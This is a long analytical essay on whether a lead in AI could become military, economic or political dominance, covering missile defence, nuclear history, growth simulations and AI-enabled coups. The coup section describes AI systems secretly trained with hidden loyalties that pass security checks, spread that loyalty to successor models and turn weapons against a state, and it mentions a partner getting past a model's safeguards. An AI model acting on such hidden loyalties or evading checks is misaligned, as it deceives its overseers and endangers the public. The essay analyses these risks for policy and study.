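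AI could help missile defence by predicting the paths of missiles and distinguishing warheads from decoys. But it would learn to recognise decoys from data about a rival's missile tests, and the rival could stage those tests to mislead it. Decoys also tend to cost much less than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of thousands of miles.

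A first strike and missile defence would work better together than either would alone. If a strike destroyed 99% of 300 missiles, three would remain. Interceptors that each had a 90% chance of stopping a missile would have a 73% chance of stopping all three. Without the first strike, the same interceptors would let about 30 missiles through.

Pimpale bases much of his case on the price of missile defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by automating engineering and paperwork, but he then considers interceptors that cost $100,000, which is a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down only to the price of the missile, and the attacker could still add cheaper decoys.

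Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development take 28% to 48% of spending and administration takes 21% to 22%. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks production can become much cheaper, because component prices also include a lot of engineering. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

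His argument also assumes that the follower's costs stay the same. A follower that can download models a few months behind the leader's would automate much of the same engineering, and its missiles and decoys would become cheaper too. The leader would gain a tenfold cost advantage only if the follower's models were too weak to do most of this work, or if the follower were much slower to use them.

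Nuclear strategists disagree about whether a strike must be perfect to be useful. Many academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, better AI could make American threats more credible even if the United States couldn't reliably disarm its rivals. But a state that expects to lose two cities can still be deterred, so it has superiority but not dominance.

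### Drones and factories

Many states have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Against those states, a lead in conventional weapons might be enough for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) doubt that AI would provide such a lead quickly. Drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, they describe a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed relatively slowly, so an AI that can design a better drone may not be able to speed up its manufacture much.

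Numbers can matter more than quality. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester derived a rule for battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If AI makes the leader's drones twice as effective but its rival has three times as many, the rival is stronger by nine to two. In real battles, terrain and radio jamming weaken this effect by preventing many units from fighting at once.

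If a lead in AI produces better navigation or targeting software, an army can install it on the drones it already owns without building new factories. The benefit would depend on how many drones it has and whether their sensors and processors are good enough. China's large manufacturing base would therefore help it resist an American lead in AI, while the United States would have less manufacturing capacity to offset a Chinese lead.

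Even if the leader in AI could defeat a nuclear power's conventional forces, it would still face that country's nuclear weapons. A government that was losing its army might threaten to use them, and the threat would become more believable as the government's survival came into doubt. The leader could take disputed islands or destroy ships far from the rival's territory, but the nuclear risk would grow as its forces approached the rival's capital.

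### How wide the gap would have to be

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out three conditions that would have to hold for artificial superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It would have to produce an extremely rapid leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress by running their own projects. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Finally, rivals would have to fail to stop the project in time, whether by sabotage or by force. The paper assumes these conditions for the sake of argument, to show that a race would be dangerous even if its supporters are right that the winner would gain such an advantage.

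Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether one step in AI capability would ever be enough for a decisive advantage. Using illustrative numbers for levels of capability, they suggest that a state might need AI at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15, and that it might have no decisive advantage over a rival at level 29. Zero Energy shows that a single generation can matter for one task. But a disarming strike requires success at several tasks at once, which helps explain why the gap might have to be so wide.

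Suppose a rival has silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and could retaliate with any one of them alone. The levels in this table are invented.

| Weapon | Leader can destroy it from level | Follower can protect it from level |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | 10 | 20 |
| Mobile launchers | 20 | 16 |
| Submarines | 30 | 25 |

The leader must reach level 30 before it can destroy everything. A follower that has reached level 16 by then will have protected its launchers, so the leader can disarm the follower only if it is still at level 15 or below. In general, the leader must reach the highest level in the attack column while the follower is still below the lowest level in the defence column. If simple netting and decoys can protect the launchers without advanced AI, no lead is large enough to disarm the follower. The example favours the defender in one respect, because it assumes that a protected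 weapon stays protected however far the leader advances.

The risk of theft makes a wide lead harder to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. They add that very fast progress would increase the risk that the leader loses control of its own AI.

Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether an AI lead turns into military advantage faster than the rival can adapt. The rival would notice thousands of new satellites or underwater sensors and could respond during the years it took to build them. It might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing the data American sensors already collected. A secret advance in software could therefore leave the rival's forces briefly vulnerable, most likely its mobile launchers. Even then, armed forces would need time to test the system and change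 their plans, and a president would have to trust an untested AI with the survival of American cities.

A rival that merely feared such an advance might add warheads, put its missiles on higher alert or let junior commanders fire them. Each step would make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. An AI lead could thus increase the danger to everyone, including whoever holds it, without bringing dominance.

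### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Few leads in military technology have been so complete. The US stockpile held two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949, according to figures the government later declassified.

These numbers overstate the United States' ability to use its bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg explains in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the bombs in the stockpile through mid-1948 were unassembled. Each weighed about 10,000 pounds and took 39 men more than two days to put together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, all in one group in Roswell, New Mexico. The bombers would have needed bases overseas to reach most Soviet targets.

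In May 1949, an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But it did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, but it could still retaliate with conventional forces and do terrible damage.

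The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States little power to dictate terms in peacetime. Communists took control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces began to blockade West Berlin that June. Truman responded with an airlift and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but those aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. American nuclear weapons may have discouraged Stalin from going further, which would have been a valuable advantage but far from domination.

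Winter-Levy emphasises that American leaders expected the public to reject a preventive strike and did not want to start another war. The Harmon committee's findings suggest that even a president determined to strike could not have counted on victory in 1949. The case for a decisive advantage is stronger for the early 1950s, when the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly but had far more bombs, and the Soviet Union could barely reach American territory.

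American intelligence also misjudged how long the US nuclear lead would last. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one weeks later. A state that leads in AI could make the same mistake, especially if its rivals keep their best models secret.

Four years was not enough for the United States to turn the atomic bomb into a usable force. The leading AI developers may be only seven to 13 months ahead of the public frontier, although faster AI research could fit more progress into each month. A state could put a new cyber capability to use within a lead that short, because software can be copied without the 39 men needed to assemble each early atomic bomb. It could not build a fleet of submarines or a working missile defence in the same time.

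## Could a lead in AI become lasting economic dominance?

A lead in AI could become lasting economic dominance if the leader's income from using AI paid for further improvements faster than rivals could copy them. In Sytsma's simulations, which RAND published on February 23, 2026, the leader ends up with at least 100 times the follower's income in about half the runs. But nearly all the runs with that result assume that a lead in technology widens by itself. Without that assumption, only about one run in 18 produces so large a gap.

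Those few runs matter because dominance in them comes from ordinary use of AI and reinvestment, without an intelligence explosion. They also cast doubt on the premise that a decisive advantage requires a lead over public AI models, since two countries can download the same model and adopt it at very different rates.

### Two blocs and four gaps

Sytsma models a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or an alliance. Both make a single good using capital, human labour and AI that can do any job a person can. The model follows four gaps between them:

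- technology: how much a unit of work produces, whether a person or an AI does it
- deployment: how much AI labour the economy uses
- hardware: the chips, datacentres and power available to run AI
- capital: other equipment and buildings, per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 is parity, 0.69 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. Let *T*, *D*, *H* and *K* stand for the four gaps and *Y* for the gap in income per person. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

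yearly change in *T* = *aT* + *βD*

yearly change in *D* = *ρT* + *bD* − *τ*(*D* − *H*)

yearly change in *H* = *μY* + *cH*

*Y* = 0.3*K* + 0.7(*T* + *D*)

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* describe how each gap would change by itself. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up, for instance by copying the leader's technology. The other terms describe how the gaps affect each other. The leader learns from using AI (*β*), better technology makes AI worth using more widely (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*).

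The *τ* term applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. In that case, *H* also replaces *D* in the first and last equations, because a bloc learns and earns only from the AI it runs. At the start, the leader gets an outside boost to technology, deployment and hardware that lasts between three months and two years and then fades.

### When a gap closes and when it grows

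In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds at once to higher productivity. The capital gap then equals *T* + *D*, and so does the income gap. Only the first two equations matter, without the *τ* term. To find out whether the gaps grow, look for a path on which both change at the same rate *g*:

*gT* = *aT* + *βD* and *gD* = *ρT* + *bD*, which together give (*g* − *a*)(*g* − *b*) = *βρ*

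If *a* and *b* are negative, the left side equals *ab* when *g* is zero and rises as *g* rises. A positive growth rate therefore solves the equation only if *βρ* is greater than *ab*. This means the lead grows if learning from use and wider use reinforce each other more strongly than copying and catch-up reduce it. Sytsma calls this reinforcing loop the "development flywheel". If *a* is positive, which is how the model represents recursive self-improvement, the technology gap adds to its own growth and a positive growth rate always exists.

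In the example below, *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. The leader starts 20% ahead in technology and 20% ahead in deployment, so its income starts 44% higher. The table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's.

| Year | Weak loop (*β* = *ρ* = 0.1) | Strong loop (*β* = *ρ* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
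| 20 | 1.05 | 14.8 |
| 30 | 1.02 | about 1,500 |

The gap closes with the weak loop, where *βρ* is 0.01 and *ab* is 0.04, and grows with the strong loop, where *βρ* is 0.09. The size of the initial lead affects only the timing. With the strong loop, halving the initial income gap (in logarithms) delays a hundredfold gap from year 25 to year 32. With the weak loop, even a tenfold lead in income would shrink to 1.4-fold in 20 years.

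### Scarce chips and slow investment

The model has four cases, because hardware can be plentiful or scarce and capital can respond quickly or slowly.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Lead grows if *βρ* > *ab* | Lead grows if *βμ* > *a*(*c* + *μ*) |
| Slow capital | Same threshold, later effect on income | Same threshold, slower growth |

Slow investment delays the leader's gains but does not change whether its lead grows. If hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment equations do not include capital, so a country that invests slowly can still extend its lead.

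Scarce hardware matters more. The leader then has to buy chips and build datacentres before it can deploy more AI and learn from it. A second loop takes over, in which the leader spends its income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from running it, and earns more. Sytsma describes the result as a moat, because the follower's lower income keeps it from building as fast.

This loop is much slower. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, all three catch-up terms are −0.2, *β* and *ρ* are 0.9, and *μ* is 0.1. The gap in logarithms eventually grows by about 70% a year when hardware is plentiful, but by only about 15% a year when it is scarce.

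### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. This table shows the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Initial head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

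In total, 2,024 runs, or 51%, reached the hundredfold gap. In another 28%, the lead was growing but still small, with the leader on average only 30% richer after 20 years. The remaining 21% converged, and that share barely changed with the length of the head start.

To become a hundred times richer per person within 20 years than a follower that started with the same income, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. The gap in total output also depends on population. If the United States were a hundred times richer per person than China, its economy would be about 24 times as large as China's, because China has roughly four times as many people.

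Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop drove 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel drove two. Runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others generally took longer.

These proportions depend heavily on the range chosen for *a*, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of that range is positive, so roughly 2,500 runs assumed an intelligence explosion. The hundredfold gap appeared in 78% of those runs and in 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about 5%. Someone who gave an explosion a 10% chance and accepted the rest of the model would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs instead of 51%.

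The top of the range comes from Eth and Davidson's work on a software intelligence explosion. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up lasts as a gap between the blocs. The calculation also depends on the assumption that only the leader automates its research. This seems doubtful, because open-weight models a few months old can already write code and run experiments.

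The flywheel produced a hundredfold run only twice, even though its condition, that *βρ* is greater than *ab*, holds in about 86% of draws with a negative *a*. Deployment soon outgrows the available hardware, and the slower hardware loop then limits growth. The 86% is weak evidence about the real world, because Sytsma had no data on *β* or *ρ* and let both range from 0 to 1.

### What a follower could do about it

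Sytsma then repeated the runs that had reached the hundredfold gap, but let the follower intervene once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research, learning and construction all at once. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

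| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the hardware loop because it disrupts several links at once. It does little against an explosion, which would continue even if the leader stopped learning from deployment. Denying earlier helps in that case, but even strong, early denial prevented the hundredfold gap only about a quarter of the time.

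Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial may matter more than its strength, but the runs without an explosion fit that conclusion poorly. In those runs, strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points, and at the fivefold mark it was three times as successful as weak denial.

The simulations also assume that the follower can carry out the policy. If the leader in AI were Chinese, the United States could carry out much of it through controls on chips. China would have less to withhold if the leader were American, although its dominance in refining rare earths gives it some leverage.

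### Does dominance still need a better model?

In Sytsma's model, a country can start with no better technology than its rival and still become dominant. If both blocs in the earlier strong-loop example start with identical technology, and the leader's only advantage is enough extra deployment to make its income 44% higher, the income gap follows exactly the same path as before and reaches 14.8-fold after 20 years. The leader learns from its wider use of AI, and by year ten its technology is 64% better.

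But lasting dominance requires a lead in technology at some point. If everything the leader learned became public at once, the technology gap would stay at zero, and the deployment gap would halve every three and a half years. For nearly all the values in the simulations, a hardware lead without a technology lead shrinks faster than the leader can rebuild it by reinvesting its income.

Chips also produce nothing in the model until someone uses them. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, as large as the biggest hardware head start in the simulations. If both countries ran the same amount of AI, the unused American chips would add nothing to the income gap.

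The second premise is therefore wrong about where a decisive lead must begin, though the model supports a weaker version of it. Dominance still requires a lead in technology, but "technology" covers much more than a downloadable AI model. It includes private data, specialised versions of public models and employees' knowledge of how to use those models. Two countries could share the same public model for years while one built a large lead in all of these.

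The duration of such a lead depends on how fast know-how spreads. Even the fastest copying in the simulations takes 2.3 years to close half a technology gap. AI models spread much faster. If followers advanced only by copying, a steady six-month lag would correspond to *a* = −2, nearly seven times the strongest value Sytsma tried. At that speed, *βρ* would have to exceed 0.4 for the lead to grow, and the strong loop in the example, at 0.09, would fall short. This comparison exaggerates the effect of copying, because followers also do their own research and a factory's working methods are harder to copy than a model's abilities.

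*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives reasons to take the learning loop seriously. In its model of a single economy, work produces data, the data trains AI to do more of the work, and data from one task can help automate others. If the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for example, reaching 1% would take ten times as long as reaching 10%. If the economy can also invest in more machines, growth becomes explosive.

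One economy can grow explosively without leaving a rival behind. Farboodi and colleagues also allow for diminishing returns to data, whereas Sytsma keeps the strength of learning constant. If the leader learns less from its millionth hour of factory data than the follower learns from its thousandth, the feedback loop weakens as the lead grows.

Even a hundredfold gap in income would not necessarily give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would lead to military or political dominance. A much richer leader could afford satellites, interceptors and submarines that it could not build during a short lead, but its rival would have the same years to protect its nuclear weapons.

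### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He labels the essay speculative.

Economies have recently grown at roughly constant rates, and two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects growth to speed up as economies get larger once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output. He illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), in which the growth rate at any moment is *k* times the size of the economy.

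For example, suppose one economy has size 60 and another has size 40, and *k* is chosen so that the larger initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. After 30 years the larger has reached 600 and the smaller 100. Three years later they stand at 6,000 and about 118, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 51. The equation breaks down soon afterwards, when it gives the larger economy infinite output. Real growth would slow before then, and the final ratio would depend on when it slowed.

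If other countries trade with one another, the leading economy has to be compared with all of theirs combined. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the combined economy of the other countries would be three times as large and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't increase eightfold, so he presumably means the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a 73% share. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

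However, no country makes everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the United States would take a long time to replace it. Davidson replies that a leader with most of the world's output could accept a temporary loss, even if cutting off trade cut everyone's output by two-thirds. The leader could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms, or separate its economy gradually.

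A country that had pulled ahead might keep its position by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But if countries claimed those resources in proportion to their economies, the leader would keep its share without increasing it.

Davidson also considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. If it acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories, it would have to double them about once a month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion within nine months. He originally expected such capital to double about once a year after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the software would by then be far better than the first AGI.

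### Copying the leader

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his argument is that others can copy the leader's technology by buying its products and taking them apart, while the leader has to discover each new technology itself. He concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Its own companies would resist that effort. An American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so much of the new production would be too, and foreign governments could tax it.

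Davidson thinks lasting economic dominance would most likely come from an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. American policy currently works against such an effort by promoting technology exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and describes the administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports may bring money and influence, but they also give foreign companies more to copy. The controls on AI chips are closer to what Davidson has in mind.

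In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo repeats his argument that copying would not speed up as much as research, so a product would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers understood it. Davidson answers that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, because a copier starts with more clues than an inventor.

Kokotajlo imagines followers whose engineers have no comparable AI, while Davidson assumes they have some. Davidson concedes that in a very fast takeoff, Germany might be unable to catch up using Chinese AI that was six months behind. He expects Germany to get equally good AI once software progress slows, but Kokotajlo thinks that by then the leader's factories could be too far ahead to catch.

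Public models therefore matter to this argument even if they never match the leader's, because they give every country with enough chips a tool for reverse-engineering the leader's products. At today's pace of progress, engineers could do a great deal with a model that was six months behind. If progress were 100 times faster, as Kokotajlo envisions, that six-month gap would equal 50 years of progress at today's pace, and he would probably be right.

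### If AI cannot do every job

Both arguments depend on AI that can replace people throughout the economy. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that the feedback from deployment is weaker as long as human labour remains important. In the earlier example, weakening the strong loop by 60% would reduce *βρ* from 0.09 to 0.036, below the threshold of 0.04, so the lead would close.

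The main uncertainty is whether robots could do physical work. If AI could do office work but not farming, construction or repairs, a leader would soon have plenty of designs but too few people to build them. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, points out in a technical note on its growth model that growth could also run into limits that no amount of labour removes quickly, such as land, energy and materials.

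Sytsma's equations also leave out several things that might limit a large lead. The follower's rate of copying stays the same however far behind it falls, although a larger gap gives it more to copy. If that rate rose with the gap, the lead would become very large but would not grow forever. In the model, the two blocs don't trade goods, and other countries don't join the follower against the leader. The model also assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI. If the leader lost control, it might own the income in name only.

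### Leaders that rivals caught

Britain had the longest lead of any industrial country and tried to protect it by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and helped build a mill there from memory. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, Britain produced only about 9% of the world's output in 1870, far below the half that Davidson's argument requires.

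Later followers caught up even faster. Japan and South Korea were far poorer in 1945, but income per person has since reached about $47,000 in both, according to Forethought, compared with $52,000 in the United States. China has reached about $19,000.

Other countries fell further behind. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) reports that Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. New technology reached Mali late and incompletely.

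AI could repeat this pattern even if everyone had the same models. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where it replaces a worker who costs $65,000. It would lose money in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If machine costs halve every three years, a country where the ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times higher will automate about ten years later.

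As with AI capability, a fixed delay produces a larger income gap when growth is faster. A ten-year delay makes the leader 1.3 times richer when growth is 3% a year and about five times richer when growth is 18%, the rate Coefficient Giving uses for a fully automated economy. A six-month delay at 18% growth makes the leader only 9% richer. For a six-month delay to produce a hundredfold gap, the leader's economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold in a year.

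A lead of months in AI models would therefore have to become a lead of many years in using them. The United States could plausibly gain such a lead over Mali, but much less plausibly over China, whose AI developers are experienced and whose manufacturing sector is the world's largest.

The history of poorer countries catching up with richer ones may also be a bad guide to an automated economy. Philip Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because imported equipment made their underused workers more productive. Once machines can replace those workers, this advantage disappears, and countries' relative incomes per person stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. In the model in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022), better robots help rich countries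 more because high wages have already led them to use more robots, and investment flows away from poorer countries.

Neither mechanism necessarily gives one great power dominance over another. If relative incomes froze at Forethought's figures, Americans would remain less than three times as rich as Chinese people. China might even gain from automation. In the simulations in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States stays ahead while AI assists human workers. Once AI agents produce things independently, the number of agents matters more, and China narrows the gap and may overtake the United States. China would need far more chips than it has now to run those agents.

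## Who would hold the advantage: a state, a company or the AI itself?

The United States leads in AI because a few American companies do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the most capable models, and their own staff can use a new model for months before customers can. The US government gains the companies' lead only if officials can obtain the models or control what the companies do with them. In June 2026 the government showed that it could make a company withdraw its best models within hours. Stopping a few people inside a company from misusing a model that outsiders didn't know about would be much harder.

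Private money pays for most AI development in the United States. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. Private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal adds that the companies understand their models better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could surprise governments.

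Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, calling AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. These companies own large datacentres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, whom they could try to brainwash.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, or a president and a few officials.

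Coups have always needed many helpers, and those helpers can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who controlled the Soviet army and the KGB tried to remove the president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Each additional helper also makes a plot more likely to be exposed. If everyone who has to know in advance has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 50 people stays secret about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), while one that needs five stays secret 77% of the time. If AI could replace 45 of the 50 people, the plot would be about ten times as likely to stay secret.

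Rulers need the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, so one way to seize or keep power is to replace them with AI systems. If those systems were loyal only to the leader, he would not have to worry about refusals. Robots cannot yet replace infantry, but much of the work of repression is reading and filing. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 residents. A government could use today's downloadable models to read intercepted messages and would not need the world's best models to do so.

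Replacing people with AI requires authority more than a lead in AI. Opponents of the government could download the same model, but they would not command the police. Open-weight models may suit a would-be dictator better than closed ones, because the developer cannot stop a government from using weights it has already downloaded. Anthropic, whose models are closed, was able to dispute the Pentagon's use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026, as Segal recounts.

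Another route is to build AI systems with hidden loyalties. A developer could train a system to serve one person secretly while behaving normally in tests. In an example from *AI-Enabled Coups*, military robots pass their security checks and later carry out a coup. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could train the same loyalty into them.

The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar problem in a 1984 lecture. His example was a compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable form) that secretly adds a back door to other software. It also copies this hidden behavior into every new version of itself, so a programmer who reads the source code finds nothing wrong.

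A plotter who wants to use hidden loyalties has to become a trusted supplier, but this does not strictly require a lead. A developer could publish an open-weight model with a hidden loyalty, and every ministry that downloaded the model would install the loyalty too. Outsiders could examine the weights, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from them. A lead would still help the plotter, because governments would want the best model and their inspectors would have only weaker AI to test it with. Governments can reduce the danger by buying from several independent developers, since the plotter would then have to corrupt all of them.

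Exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy is the route that does depend on a lead. A group with such access could build up power until nobody could stop it. Leading developers may already be seven to 13 months ahead of the public frontier if we count unreleased models, and AISI's Zero Energy test showed that models can go from constant failure at hacking to constant success in one generation. Exclusive access would be less useful for political strategy, because a political strategy is much harder to test than an attack program.

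| Route | Does it need a lead beyond the public frontier? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing officials, soldiers and police | No, if public models can do the work | Authority over the institutions, and robots for physical work |
| Hidden loyalties | No, though a lead makes them easier to sell and harder to detect | A position as a trusted supplier |
| Exclusive access to the strongest capabilities | Yes | Secrecy, many chips and time to use them |

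The premise that only a lead over public models can be decisive is weaker within a country than between countries, because a president who already commands an army has more use for obedient helpers than for a lead over the opposition's models.

### A company without an army

A company that openly defied its government would probably lose. It needs the state's courts and usually its electricity grid, and soldiers could enter its datacentres. To win, the company would need its AI to disable the state's forces before they arrived. It would gain more from AI in the state's military that was secretly loyal to the company than from a better model, because that AI could turn the state's own weapons against the state.

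The US government has restricted access to a company's AI models by letter, without using force. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer.

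On June 26 the government let a group of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, 19 days after the order (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

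The law was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department probably relied on a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. When a customer abroad sends a question to Fable, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether the company has exported anything.

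Anthropic complied the same day anyway. A government can therefore stop a company from selling a model well before any court decides whether the government has that power. This is a strong check on a company that depends on customers for money, but a weak one on a group that wants to use the model in secret. The order reduced the number of people with access to the models for 19 days but, as Anthropic describes it, did not stop the company's American employees from using either model or training the next one.

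The government depends on the companies too. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", even though American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. Chatham House adds that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If only one company had a model that could win a war, its government would be even more reluctant to shut the company down.

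States with no leading AI companies of their own have far less influence over them. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later because of the American order. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Segal thinks AI companies could themselves cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

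Companies have dominated weaker states before. By 1803 the British East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and it went on to conquer most of India. But Parliament could change the terms of the company's charter, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. A leading AI company might likewise become very powerful abroad while its own government could still control it.

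In China, the state would probably gain control of a company's lead more quickly. For a decade the government has pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy that speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI from companies to the armed forces. This makes a revolt by a company less likely, but it leaves fewer independent institutions to resist a leader who replaces officials with AI.

### Thirty days of early access

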